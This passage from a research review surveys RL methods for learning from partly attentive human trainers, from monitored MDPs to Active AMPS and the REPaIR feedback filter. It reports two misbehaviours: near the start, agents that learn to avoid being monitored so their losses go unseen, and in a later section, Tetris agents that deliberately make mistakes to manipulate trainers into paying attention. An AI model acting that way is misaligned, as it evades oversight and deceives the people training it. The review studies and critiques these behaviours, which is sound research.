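If the agent records unseen rewards as zero, it can appear to improve its score by avoiding supervision. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with three locations, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B earns 2 points in one direction and loses 10 in the other, a total of −8. A round trip between B and C earns 1 and loses 1, a total of 0, so the agent should prefer it. Before each move, the agent can choose whether to have the move monitored, and monitoring carries no penalty.

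An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero will ask for monitoring only when it expects to gain points. It then records +2 for a round trip between A and B and +1 for one between B and C, so it chooses the first, which actually loses 8 points. In the earlier example of the shelf and the rack, the agent preferred the worse option because of where the trainer happened to be looking. Here the agent can control when it is observed, and it learns to leave its losses unobserved.

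Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling unseen rewards on three versions of a 3-by-3 grid. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 0.2 points for each monitored step, and in two versions lost 10 points for stepping on certain squares. In two versions the agent could ask for monitoring at any step, while in the third it had to press a button in one corner to turn the monitor on or off. The best policy was to reach the goal safely without monitoring, though in the button version the agent first had to turn the monitor off if it was on at the start.

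The agent that counted unseen rewards as zero walked straight across the penalty squares unmonitored and asked for monitoring only as it reached the goal. Another agent skipped its update whenever the reward was hidden. This may sound safer, but it never learned the value of acting unmonitored. It paid for monitoring at every step, and in the button version it moved at random when the monitor was off. (TAMER also skips silent steps, but it predicts the trainer's feedback for an action without regard to whether the trainer is present, so it avoids this particular problem.)

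Two other agents kept separate Q-values for the environment and the monitor. Both learned the best policy when they could ask for monitoring, but failed when they had to use the button. One got stuck against a wall because its two sets of Q-values were highest for different directions. The other always prioritised the task, so it never made the detour to turn the monitor off.

Only the agent with a learned reward model found the best policy in all three versions. For each environment state and action, it stored the average of the rewards it had seen, and it used this average in its Q-learning updates whether or not the current reward was visible. Because the average did not depend on the monitor's state, once the agent had lost 10 points on a square while monitored, it expected to lose 10 there unmonitored too. A household robot could similarly learn that spilling water is bad even when nobody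 is home.

The agent still has to see each reward often enough to estimate it. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method eventually finds the best policy if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to keep returning to every combination of environment and monitor states, every environment reward must be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must show either the true reward or nothing.

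People may break the last condition in ways described in earlier sections, such as pressing a button carelessly. Even when every visible reward is true, the average can be wrong if the trainer's decision to respond depends on the outcome. Suppose a robot puts a plate away properly 90% of the time, which deserves +1, and chips it 10% of the time, which deserves −1. The true average is 0.8. If the trainer comments only on chipped plates, the robot sees only −1 and learns an average of −1. To correct this, it would need a model of the trainer's silence, such as the one by Loftin and colleagues.

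### Finding out what the rewards are

A reward model is useful only once the agent has seen the rewards, and common exploration methods are poor at finding hidden ones. Many rely on optimism. The agent first assumes that every untested action is excellent, then tries it and lowers its estimate if the reward is disappointing. This works because the agent normally sees the reward and can correct its estimate.

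*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how optimism fails in a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which loses it points. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and walks to the nearer one. It sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate, and it walks to the same coin again. It never presses the button, because it knows that doing so loses points and believes it can get a large reward without pressing it.

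Their alternative does not use rewards to decide where to explore. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each combined state of the environment and the monitor. At step t, it finds the least-tried combination, which it has tried N times, and calculates

log(t) / N

If the result is above a set threshold, the agent goes to that combination and tries it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With a threshold of 1 and natural logarithms, it aims to have tried each combination about 7 times by step 1,000 and about 14 times by step 1,000,000. Exploration therefore never stops, but it takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

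To reach its target, the agent uses a second set of values that estimate how quickly each action leads there. It learns these values from whether it arrived, which it can always observe, so hidden rewards cannot distort them.

Parisi and colleagues tested this method in several small worlds with five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. The others required the agent to take a penalty for each observation, press a button, ask whichever of several experts was available, or complete a sequence of penalized actions. Of the six methods tested, only theirs found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination of world and monitor. The purely optimistic agent settled on worse policies even with the random monitor.

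However, the method would be risky in a kitchen, because it guarantees success by trying every action repeatedly, including dangerous ones, whether or not someone can step in. One of the test worlds contained toxic clouds that took 10 points from the agent, which is acceptable in a simulator. AMPS has the opposite weakness, since a robot that is rarely watched may never discover that the shelf is better than the rack.

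### Assuming the worst about what stays hidden

Some rewards may never become visible, however long the agent explores. For instance, the owner may never go into the garage. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent should eventually assume such rewards are as bad as possible and choose the best policy under that assumption.

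In the paper's example, an agent knows that going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. It should therefore go up, even though it may miss the treasure.

An agent that was pessimistic from the start would never try anything new. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore divide its time between two kinds of episode. In some, it acts on its pessimistic estimates. In others, it goes looking for rewards that it has never seen. To decide where to look, it calculates the highest plausible probability that another attempt will reveal the reward. After n attempts that revealed nothing, this is

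1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets how much evidence the agent needs before it gives up. With β = 3, the probability is 0.95 after one failed attempt, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. In the experiments, searching also took up a decreasing share of the episodes.

The results are good for simulated tasks of this size. The new method did better than the directed exploration in *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. In a separate test, entering certain squares lost the agent 10 points, but the agent never saw this penalty. With the older method, it kept visiting those squares, while with the new one it learned to avoid them, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5% of the time. When the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps to find the best policy. A robot that already knew when its owner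 was usually home might also learn faster.

Kazemipour and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many steps the agent spends following a policy that is clearly worse than the best cautious one. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest probability of seeing a reward, excluding rewards the agent can never see. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.05, the limit rises about 20-fold. They show in a simpler setting that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable, so even a very good algorithm will learn slowly about something its trainer seldom watches.

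This kind of pessimism is more flexible than the approved list in AMPS. When an AMPS robot is alone, it won't choose an action the trainer dislikes if it has an approved alternative, and it treats a slight fault and a disaster the same way. The pessimistic agent can accept a small known penalty to avoid something that could be much worse. But it needs numerical rewards with a known lower limit, which a trainer with two buttons does not provide.

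### Generalising from watched to unwatched places

All of these methods store a separate table entry for each state, so the robot cannot use what it learns about a plate on one shelf for a plate on another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the tables with neural networks, which can apply what they have learned to similar states. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room of 10 by 10 squares. It earns 1 point for watering a dry or partly dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The room has more than 10^21 possible states, which is far too many to store in a table.

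In one test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. Under the earlier theory, this task is unsolvable because the robot can never check whether plants on the right need watering too. But when the robot used a neural network as its reward model, it watered the plants almost equally well in both halves. The model's average squared error in predicting rewards was also nearly identical in the two halves, with a ratio of 1.004 (unwatched to watched).

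The researchers then added four cacti to the unwatched half, where watering one cost 1 point. The robot's input distinguished cacti from other plants, but the robot had never seen the reward for watering one. It watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The error in the unwatched half rose to more than two billion times the error in the watched half. That ratio exaggerates the problem because the watched error was close to zero, but the robot was still doing the wrong thing. A robot that learned with cups could make the same mistake with its first plate.

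To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted a method from *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021). They trained 500 reward models on the same watched examples, each from a different random starting point. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and may differ for unfamiliar ones. The robot repeatedly samples some of the models, such as ten, and improves its policy using the average of the few under which the policy scores lowest.

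Suppose seven of the ten models predict +1 for watering a strange plant and three predict −1. The average is +0.4, so an ordinary robot would water it. The average of the five lowest predictions is −0.2, so a cautious robot would leave the plant alone if this were its only decision. If all ten models predict +1 for a familiar plant, both robots will water it.

In the test of this method, the watched half contained ordinary plants and cacti, while the unwatched half also contained five new types of plant. With a single reward model, the robot watered one of the new types about four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants in the watched half. The cautious policies watered that new type about 80% less often and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. Using only the worst of the ten models, instead of the worst five, made little further difference.

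Nearly all of this improvement came from one new type, because the robot rarely or never watered the other four even without the cautious method. The estimate for that type without the method is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 8 waterings per episode.

The robot in this test had also learned from the watched cacti that some plants should be left dry. In the earlier test, it had no such example, so all 500 models might have agreed that cacti need water. A robot that relies on disagreement between its models would then have watered them too. A trainer could reduce this risk by occasionally watching the robot deal with something it should leave alone.

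## Asking for attention and keeping it

AMPS leaves the trainer to decide when to watch, but a trainer who is washing dishes can't know that the robot is about to pick up its first plate. The robot can choose the moment better because it has a record of what the trainer has already approved.

### Asking where the trainer has approved nothing

In 2019, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues extended AMPS so that the robot can call the trainer over. In their method, Active AMPS, the robot makes a request when no action in the current state has net feedback of at least δ, a threshold they set to 1, and at least t actions have passed since the last request. After a request, the robot acts as a watched AMPS robot would, on the assumption that the trainer comes. Without a request, it acts as if it were alone.

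Suppose t is 2 and the robot is holding a cup. The trainer has already marked one way of putting it away as good, so the robot doesn't ask. When the robot picks up a plate, it has no approved action, so it calls the trainer if it has taken two actions since its last request. If the trainer approves of putting the plate in the rack, the robot stops asking in that state. If the trainer disapproves or says nothing, the robot will ask again on a later visit to that state.

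The paper's pseudocode (a step-by-step listing of the algorithm) reverses the first condition, so the robot asks when some action has already reached the threshold. A robot that followed this listing from scratch and got feedback only by asking would never ask, because no action could reach the threshold before the first request. The reported results fit only the version in the paper's text.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated version of their cup-sorting task, with t = 2 and a simulated trainer who was always right. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes each.

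| Method | Area under the learning curve | Actions watched |
|---|---|---|
| Active AMPS | 8,881 | 18.7 |
| AMPS with requests at fixed intervals | 8,000 | 184.7 |
| Policy shaping, every third action watched | 6,987 | 203.1 |
| Q-learning, no trainer | 5,738 | 0 |

A perfect agent would score about 9,500. Active AMPS came closer to this than the fixed-interval version did, while using a tenth of the attention, partly because few of the task's states matter. Cups of the same colour are interchangeable, so there are 36 ways to arrange them, and only nine of these have no cup in the wrong box. The robot's 18.7 requests come to about two for each of those nine arrangements.

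The other reason has less to do with good timing than with how much the robot experiments. A watched AMPS robot tries something new half the time, and in this task it may declare the job finished too early, which ends the episode with a penalty. The fixed-interval robot keeps experimenting in states where it already has an approved action, while the Active AMPS robot stops. A fixed-interval robot that also stopped experimenting in those states might close much of the gap.

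The rule suits the simulated trainer, which approves of at least one action in every state and always expresses that approval. A real trainer who comments only on mistakes would never raise any action's net feedback to 1, so the robot would keep asking for as long as it ran. The robot can also stop asking too early. Once the trainer has approved of the rack, the robot never asks about the shelf, even if the shelf is better.

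### A test with people who had other work

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to sort the cups while copying lists of eight-letter words by hand at another workstation. Each person completed three rounds, each lasting twelve robot actions, or about 15 minutes. In one round the robot used Active AMPS, in another it asked for feedback after every two unwatched actions, and in the third it used ordinary AMPS and people chose when to watch. When the robot asked for feedback, it waited for its camera to detect the person's red jacket before moving.

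| Average per person | Active AMPS | Fixed intervals | Own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions judged | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Words copied | 136 | 120 | 77 |
| Annoyance (1 to 4) | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.83 |

The differences in actions judged and words copied are statistically significant, but those in annoyance are not.

Dividing the words by the number of actions that people did not judge gives about 15 words per action for both robots that asked, and 12 when people chose their own times. A request therefore seems to have taken up little more than the time people spent watching. Those who chose their own times lost more time, perhaps because they kept checking on the robot, or walked over in the middle of an action and had to wait for the next.

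Copying words is easy to resume after an interruption, however. *TanCRAFT* (2026), a paper on a system that warns people about assembly errors, summarises earlier studies showing that unsolicited messages can slow people down, cause mistakes, annoy them and make them anxious, and that the effects depend on what the person is doing when the message arrives. A trainer following a difficult recipe would probably be disrupted more than one copying a list of words.

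The robots learned about equally well in all three rounds. To measure this, the researchers continued each robot's training in the simulator for ten episodes without feedback. The average areas were 761.8 for Active AMPS, 761.0 for fixed intervals and 761.4 for people's own choice, with standard deviations of about 119. Participants' ratings of how well and how quickly the robot learned did not differ significantly either.

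Twelve actions could hardly have produced a difference. A perfect run takes five actions, so each round covered little more than two runs. The robot had also been trained for 47 actions before the study, and it started every round from the same point. After that training, it had approved actions for every state on its direct route except the one with one cup of each colour in place. With so little left to learn, even a poor way of timing requests would have scored about as well as a good one. The equal scores are therefore very weak evidence that a robot can do without the feedback it didn't ask for.

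The amount of work people saved also depended on where in the training run the study started. In the run the researchers used, Active AMPS would have first skipped a request at action 21 and stopped making requests at action 73. A study of the first twelve actions would have shown no saving over fixed intervals, and one that began after action 73 would have shown no requests.

The study shows that people get more of their own work done when the robot decides when they should watch, at least over a quarter of an hour. Three participants wanted multitasking to be even easier, for instance by giving feedback from the copying station. Each request would then interrupt the trainer's work less, but the trainer might not see the action properly from there.

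### Other rules for when to ask

Net feedback is only useful if the robot returns to the same state. With more complex surroundings, a robot needs a measure of confidence that also covers states it has never visited. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, trained a neural network to output two numbers for each action, the amount of evidence that it is good and the amount that it is bad. If the two add up to n, the agent's confidence is

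n / (n + 2)

and it asks only when this is below a threshold. They chose thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 by trying several values. These correspond to about 1.3 and 2 units of evidence, so the agent stops asking almost as soon as an Active AMPS robot does. But this measure ignores whether the evidence agrees. One unit for an action and one against it give a confidence of 0.5, and the agent stops asking, while an Active AMPS robot would see net feedback of zero and ask again.

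The feedback came from electrodes on the scalp, which picked up a person's reaction to seeing a mistake. This signal was very noisy, so Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with feedback that was right 60% or 70% of the time. The task was to steer a robot arm around an obstacle. When the agent asked about every action instead of only the uncertain ones, with the same total amount of feedback, the policy it learned from feedback did 55% worse at 60% accuracy and 43% worse at 70%. The arm went back to the start after each collision, so the agent used up feedback on the familiar path to the obstacle instead of saving it for steering around it. Of the six people who tried the system, four produced signals clear enough to train a useful policy.

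A fixed threshold may stop working as the agent improves. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) found that, in simulated driving, uncertainty estimates with a preset threshold poorly matched when people would have stepped in.

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method in which the robot uses its results instead of its confidence to decide when to ask for help. It asks if its performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps, provided that it has requests left in its budget and a cooldown has passed since the last one. The cooldown serves the same purpose as t in Active AMPS. When the robot asks, a simulated expert supplies the next action, so the robot gets a demonstration rather than a judgement.

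They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube:

| When the robot asks | Success rate | Budget used | Return after charging for requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ and asking at random both needed half as many requests as constant asking. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that stalled progress is a good time to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this result to the simplicity of the task, where help is about equally useful at any time. They argue that SPARQ spreads its requests more evenly, which could matter to a tired trainer, but the experiment had no human participants.

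Even on a harder task, the rule would react only after something had gone wrong, so the robot would try its first plate alone. A robot that was steadily getting better at something its trainer disliked would never ask. In the rule's favour, the supervisors in *Q-OIL* also tended to step in when progress stalled. But their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 52% to 70% of cases, so a stuck robot shouldn't treat the trainer's answer as certainly right.

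In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) take the quality of help into account. From records of simulated missions, their robot learns to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much with a person's help. It tends to ask when it predicts little progress alone and a lot with help. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, and at the same time checked photographs of objects it had detected. Each person worked for ten minutes without alerts, ten with a fixed rule (an alert if the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds) and ten with the learned rule.

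| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest when the robot never interrupted. Participants explained that alerts saved them from monitoring the robot constantly. In the word-copying study, people also wrote more per unwatched action when they could rely on the robot to call them. A designer who considers only the burden of each interruption will therefore set the number of requests too low.

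These supervisors gave the robot directions, which either got it moving or didn't. A single "good" or "bad" seldom improves a robot's behaviour immediately, so a robot learning when to request evaluative feedback would need to measure success over a longer period.

A robot can also need less help if it learns more from the help it gets. In *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), robots selected the most informative samples to learn from, which raised success rates by 24.9% with 9.3% fewer interventions across ten real tasks.

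### How a request changes the answer

People may give different feedback when a system asks for it than when they volunteer it. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality beside a robot and judged whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group opened the feedback panel whenever they liked, while the other group saw it after every third crate.

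The prompted group gave more feedback, 9.2 marks per person against 5.2, with no credible difference in mental effort. But 93% of their marks were positive, against 78% in the other group, and the marks were a much poorer guide to how safe people later said they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people answered about the last few moments, although the robot's worst behaviour might have come earlier. The prompt also appeared just as a job was done, and it asked about "sufficient distance", which the robot's automatic stop technically always ensured.

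Active AMPS avoids part of this problem by asking before the action and waiting for the trainer to arrive, so the trainer sees what they are judging. But the robot still chooses which actions they see. If it accepts feedback only after a request, a trainer who notices a bad action between requests can't report it. Leaving the buttons active all the time would fix this with almost no downside.

### Acting badly to get noticed

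A robot can also try to keep its trainer engaged without asking. Knox and colleagues designed Tetris agents that played worse when feedback became rarer. After a run of moves that all received feedback, a single move without it cut the agent's estimate of the feedback rate from 100% to 20%, and a second cut it to 4%. The lower the estimate, the more often the agent chose its second-best placement, a mediocre one or the worst instead of its best.

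The experiment had three groups. In the first, 19 trainers had agents that always chose the placement they rated highest. In the second, 30 trainers had agents that misbehaved when their own trainer was silent. In the third, another 30 trainers had agents that responded instead to the feedback rate of a trainer in the second group, so these agents played equally badly, but their own trainers could not influence the misbehavior.

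The agents that misbehaved did not draw significantly more feedback overall, and they learned less. Knox and colleagues tested them afterwards with the deliberate mistakes switched off, so their worse performance reflects what they had learned and not just the bad moves.

Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that misbehaviour can increase attention, because the first two groups differed with marginal significance among trainers whose agents became reasonably good. This comparison keeps 16 of the 19 trainers in the first group but only 10 of the 30 in each of the others, partly because removing one trainer also removed the one paired with them. Since misbehaviour affected how well the agents learned, it also affected which trainers stayed in the comparison. Trainers who could produce a good agent despite its deliberate mistakes may have been more diligent to begin with.

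Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse learning. Feedback on poor moves helps an agent tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, but it needs to tell the best from the second-best. Trainers may also have become frustrated and judged less carefully. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judge an action against the learner's past behaviour. This suggests a third explanation, that trainers may overpraise the ordinary moves of an agent that makes deliberate mistakes.

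Some would object to this approach even if it worked, because the agent is manipulating its trainer. Knox and colleagues use that word, and add that an agent with this power should not always use it. A trainer can turn down a spoken request for attention, but can't turn down a deliberate failure that they don't recognise as a request. And if some of the robot's failures are deliberate, the trainer can't tell from them whether it is ready to be left alone with the glasses.

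Asking the trainer to "please watch this one" is honest and breaks nothing, whereas an agent that makes mistakes to get attention performs worse and may still not get it. One could argue that pupils have always behaved this way with teachers, and that dropping a plastic cup does little harm, but this would be more persuasive if the mistakes had led to better learning.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that misleading trainers is unnecessary. Knox and colleagues told 27 people that they were teaching an agent and another 30 that they were rating a recording. The two groups gave about the same amount of feedback and produced equally good agents.

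### Showing trainers how the agent is doing

Trainers might also stay interested if they could see the effect of their feedback. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), 51 people trained Tetris agents online for up to a week. Some saw only the game, while others also saw a bar chart of either the lines the agent had cleared in each game or its uncertainty about each move. Uncertainty here meant that the board looked unlike any on which the agent had already received feedback.

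| | Game only | With performance | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, relative to game only | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

Both charts significantly increased the amount of feedback. The differences in lines cleared were not significant, because trainers varied so much, but the group that gave by far the most feedback trained the weakest agents on average.

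Li and colleagues explain this with the saying "you get what you measure". Any feedback on a move, right or wrong, reduced the agent's uncertainty on similar boards, so trainers could shrink the bars by pressing either button. To test this, they took the records of trainers who saw only the game and added random marks to some of the unmarked moves. With random marks on 25% of those moves, the agents were about as weak as those in the uncertainty group. Careless presses could therefore account for the result, but the test doesn't show that trainers made them. After the first 400 moves, a rate of 50% reproduced the agents' uncertainty better than 25% did.

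An honest display can thus steer trainers as much as a deliberate mistake does. The performance chart encouraged trainers to improve the player, which they already wanted to do, while the uncertainty chart gave them a second goal that competed with this one. An agent can still use its uncertainty to decide when to ask, as Active AMPS does, but it should probably not show the trainer a score that falls with every press. For a household robot, a count of plates put away safely would be a better display.

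### Choosing how often to ask

To decide how often to ask, a designer has to weigh the robot's learning against the trainer's time. *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, builds this into the learning problem, so that the agent chooses when to observe its reward and takes the cost of doing so into account. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, use a simple formula for language-model agents that ask their users questions:

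utility = task reward − λ × attention cost

Here λ is the amount of reward the user would give up to reduce the attention penalty by one unit. Each question adds one unit to the penalty, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent didn't need to ask it.

In customer-service tasks with simulated users, a limit of one to three questions reduced the attention required from users by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward. On average, the reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7 and the attention required fell from 29.5 to 13.7, both out of 100. The agent therefore lost about 0.3 points of reward for each point of attention saved, so users who value a point of attention at more than that are better off with the limit.

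The same calculation applies to the simulated cup-sorting robot. With 18.7 watched actions, Active AMPS earned 3,143 more points of reward than Q-learning, or 168 per watched action. The fixed-interval version gained about 12 per watched action. If an interruption is as bad for the trainer as losing 50 points, only Active AMPS is worth the interruptions. These are averages, though, and early requests are probably worth more than late ones.

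The threshold δ determines how sure the robot must be before it stops asking. If the trainer's marks are right 90% of the time (C = 0.9), an action with net feedback of 1 still has a 10% chance of being bad. At 2 the chance is 1.2%, and at 3 it is 0.14%. Because wrong marks cancel right ones, raising a good action's net feedback by one takes about 1/(2C − 1) more marks, or 1.25 when C = 0.9.

Raising δ from 1 to 2 therefore adds about 1.25 interruptions and lowers the risk of wrongly approving an action by 8.8 percentage points. This is worthwhile if a wrong approval would do more harm than about 14 interruptions (1.25/0.088). Raising δ from 2 to 3 is worthwhile only if it would do more harm than about 115. The harm is the total from every time the robot would repeat the action before someone corrected it. δ = 1 is enough for a plastic cup in the wrong box, but 2 or 3 is more sensible for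 a stack of plates too near the edge of the counter.

With a less reliable trainer, the second step becomes worthwhile much sooner. At C = 0.7, the two figures are about 17 and 30. All of this assumes that the trainer's mistakes are independent, so the extra marks should come from separate visits rather than one distracted spell. Raising δ changes only when the robot asks for attention. When alone, the robot will still repeat an action with a single "good" unless the designer also raises the standard for its approved list.

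The spacing t mainly affects how quickly the requests come. The robot can ask about at most one in every t + 1 actions, which is a third of them at t = 2 and a tenth at t = 9. Nineteen requests would take at least 55 actions at t = 2 and 181 at t = 9, or roughly one hour and three hours if each action takes about a minute. A designer could therefore base t on the share of time the trainer is willing to give. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H similarly advise adjusting the cooldown until the rate of requests matches the budget. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest that t could grow during training, so that most of the feedback comes early.

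A longer gap t leaves the robot alone more often in states where it has no approved action and falls back on trial and error. If the first plate appears one action after a request about a cup, an Active AMPS robot will try actions on the plate unwatched. The designer should waive t when a mistake could do serious harm. When mistakes do little harm, t can serve as a minimum, after which the robot waits for its trainer to reach a natural break.

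The robot could also put the plate aside. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse software agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, ask the person, or leave the question open and do work that doesn't depend on it. They show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the answer may arrive while it is working. The robot could call its trainer as soon as it sees the plate, then continue with the cups. If the trainer has a one-in-five chance of being free at each action, the average wait is five actions, about as long as it takes to put away four cups and pick up the plate.

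## Filtering out feedback given without attention

Even with a camera and well-timed requests for attention, a robot will miss some of the trainer's lapses, and feedback from those periods will end up in its data. A filter is meant to find the incorrect feedback afterwards by comparing it with other information the robot has.

### Comparing marks with the reward

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, compare marks with the reward the robot went on to earn. Their algorithm, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), looks at each episode's return, meaning the total reward from start to finish. For each action in each state, it stores the best return of any episode in which the robot took that action. It then places this figure on a scale from the lowest to the highest figure stored for any action:

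x = (best return for this action − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Trust in praise for the action is x, and trust in blame is 1 − x. With policy shaping, REPaIR keeps a mark if trust in it is at least 0.35, inverts it if trust is 0.05 or less, and discards it otherwise.

Suppose the stored returns in the cup-sorting task run from −20 to 96. An action with a best return of 90 has x = 110/116, or 0.95, so REPaIR keeps any praise for it. Blame has a trust of 0.052, just above the lower threshold, so REPaIR discards it. At a best return of 92, trust in blame falls to 0.03, and REPaIR counts each "bad" as a "good". The full set of outcomes is:

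| Best return after the action | Praise | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90.2 | Kept | Inverted |
| 55.4 to 90.2 | Kept | Discarded |
| 20.6 to 55.4 | Kept | Kept |
| −14.2 to 20.6 | Discarded | Kept |
| Below −14.2 | Inverted | Kept |

If the trainer presses "bad" three times without looking and the robot still finishes the job well, the three marks count as praise. This can undo careless negative feedback that would otherwise make the robot avoid a good action for a long time.

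However, the rule treats mistakes that the robot can reverse as good actions. A robot that puts a cup in the wrong box and takes it out again loses only 2 points, so it can still score 94. If it does, REPaIR will invert a careful trainer's "bad" for the wrong placement. The filter can separate disastrous actions from harmless ones, but it's poor at separating the best action from a slightly worse one.

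### How well REPaIR worked

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. They made the feedback correct in a randomly chosen share of the states and wrong in the rest. They added REPaIR to policy shaping and to two methods that combine TAMER with an ordinary reward. TAMER-P follows the predicted feedback with some probability and otherwise acts on its Q-values. TAMER-W adds the predicted feedback, multiplied by a weight, to the Q-values.

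Each method has a setting for how much to trust the trainer. The researchers fixed this setting at 0.8 when they used REPaIR and tried ten values when they did not use REPaIR. The table shows how many of those ten versions did significantly worse or better than the version with REPaIR.

| States with correct feedback | Policy shaping | TAMER-P | TAMER-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 worse, 4 better | 7 worse, 2 better | 7 worse, 2 better |
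| 20% | 6 worse, 0 better | 7 worse, 2 better | 7 worse, 1 better |
| 40% | 10 worse, 0 better | 8 worse, 0 better | 10 worse, 0 better |
| 60% | 5 worse, 3 better | 0 worse, 4 better | 3 worse, 4 better |
| 80% | 5 worse, 2 better | 0 worse, 4 better | 3 worse, 3 better |
| 100% | 6 worse, 3 better | 3 worse, 5 better | 1 worse, 6 better |

REPaIR helped most when more than half of the feedback was wrong, which is unlikely even with a distracted human trainer. The trainer in the earlier example, who watches 80% of the time and presses at random otherwise, is right 86% of the time. When feedback was about that accurate, REPaIR improved on about half of the policy shaping versions and did little for TAMER.

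When the feedback was perfect, adding REPaIR to TAMER usually made TAMER perform worse. This is probably because the researchers used stricter thresholds for TAMER, keeping a mark only if its trust was at least 0.85 for TAMER-P or 0.95 for TAMER-W. At 0.95, REPaIR keeps blame only for actions whose best return is in the bottom 5% of the range, so it throws away most of a good trainer's feedback on mistakes.

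Another test of REPaIR used a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. The "trainer" was an object detector, which gave positive feedback when the gripper moved closer to the cup. In a quarter of the positions, the arm completely blocked the camera's view of the cup, so the detector could wrongly give negative feedback. Over 40 episodes, policy shaping with REPaIR had an average area under the learning curve of 1,788, compared with 1,680 without it at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

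### Errors that depend on the state and errors that depend on time

The object detector suited REPaIR well because the detector's main errors depended on where the arm was, and Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed the algorithm for such errors. They give the example of a human trainer who doesn't understand how far the robot's joints can bend, and so praises impossible movements near the limits but gives accurate feedback elsewhere.

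In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert deliberately created such a misunderstanding. They asked 28 people to advise a robot that was sorting blue and orange objects into boxes. The boxes had coloured labels, but the correct box depended on an object's weight, which people couldn't see. Participants gave good advice about picking objects up and much worse advice about which box to use. Their method, LUNAA, decides how far to trust advice in each state using REPaIR's score and a measure of how consistent that advice has been. It learned faster than a method that gradually relied less on people in every state.

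Inattention produces a different pattern. A trainer who is washing dishes gives unreliable feedback on whatever the robot is doing, and reliable feedback on the same actions an hour later. The timing of feedback is therefore useful for filtering, but REPaIR doesn't use it. If it discards negative feedback for an action, it discards what the trainer gave while attentive along with what the trainer gave while distracted. And if the returns contradict five pieces of feedback in a row, REPaIR is no more likely to discard the sixth.

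REPaIR can still catch some careless marks, since it detects marks that conflict with the reward, whatever the cause. It will do worst on new actions, where the robot has few returns to compare with the marks. For example, if the robot tries the shelf for the first time and then makes an unrelated mistake that ruins the episode, REPaIR may discard or invert well-deserved praise for the shelf. A later success would correct this, because the stored return can only go up.

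Careless feedback is hard to recognise from response time, because a fast response could come from an expert, a confused trainer or someone pressing without looking. A slow response can show doubt. In one of the sorting tasks that Scherf and colleagues ran, people took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.27 seconds to give routine advice. But when they were confidently wrong about the colours, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave routine advice (1.60 seconds against 1.81).

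### Why a filter needs something it can trust

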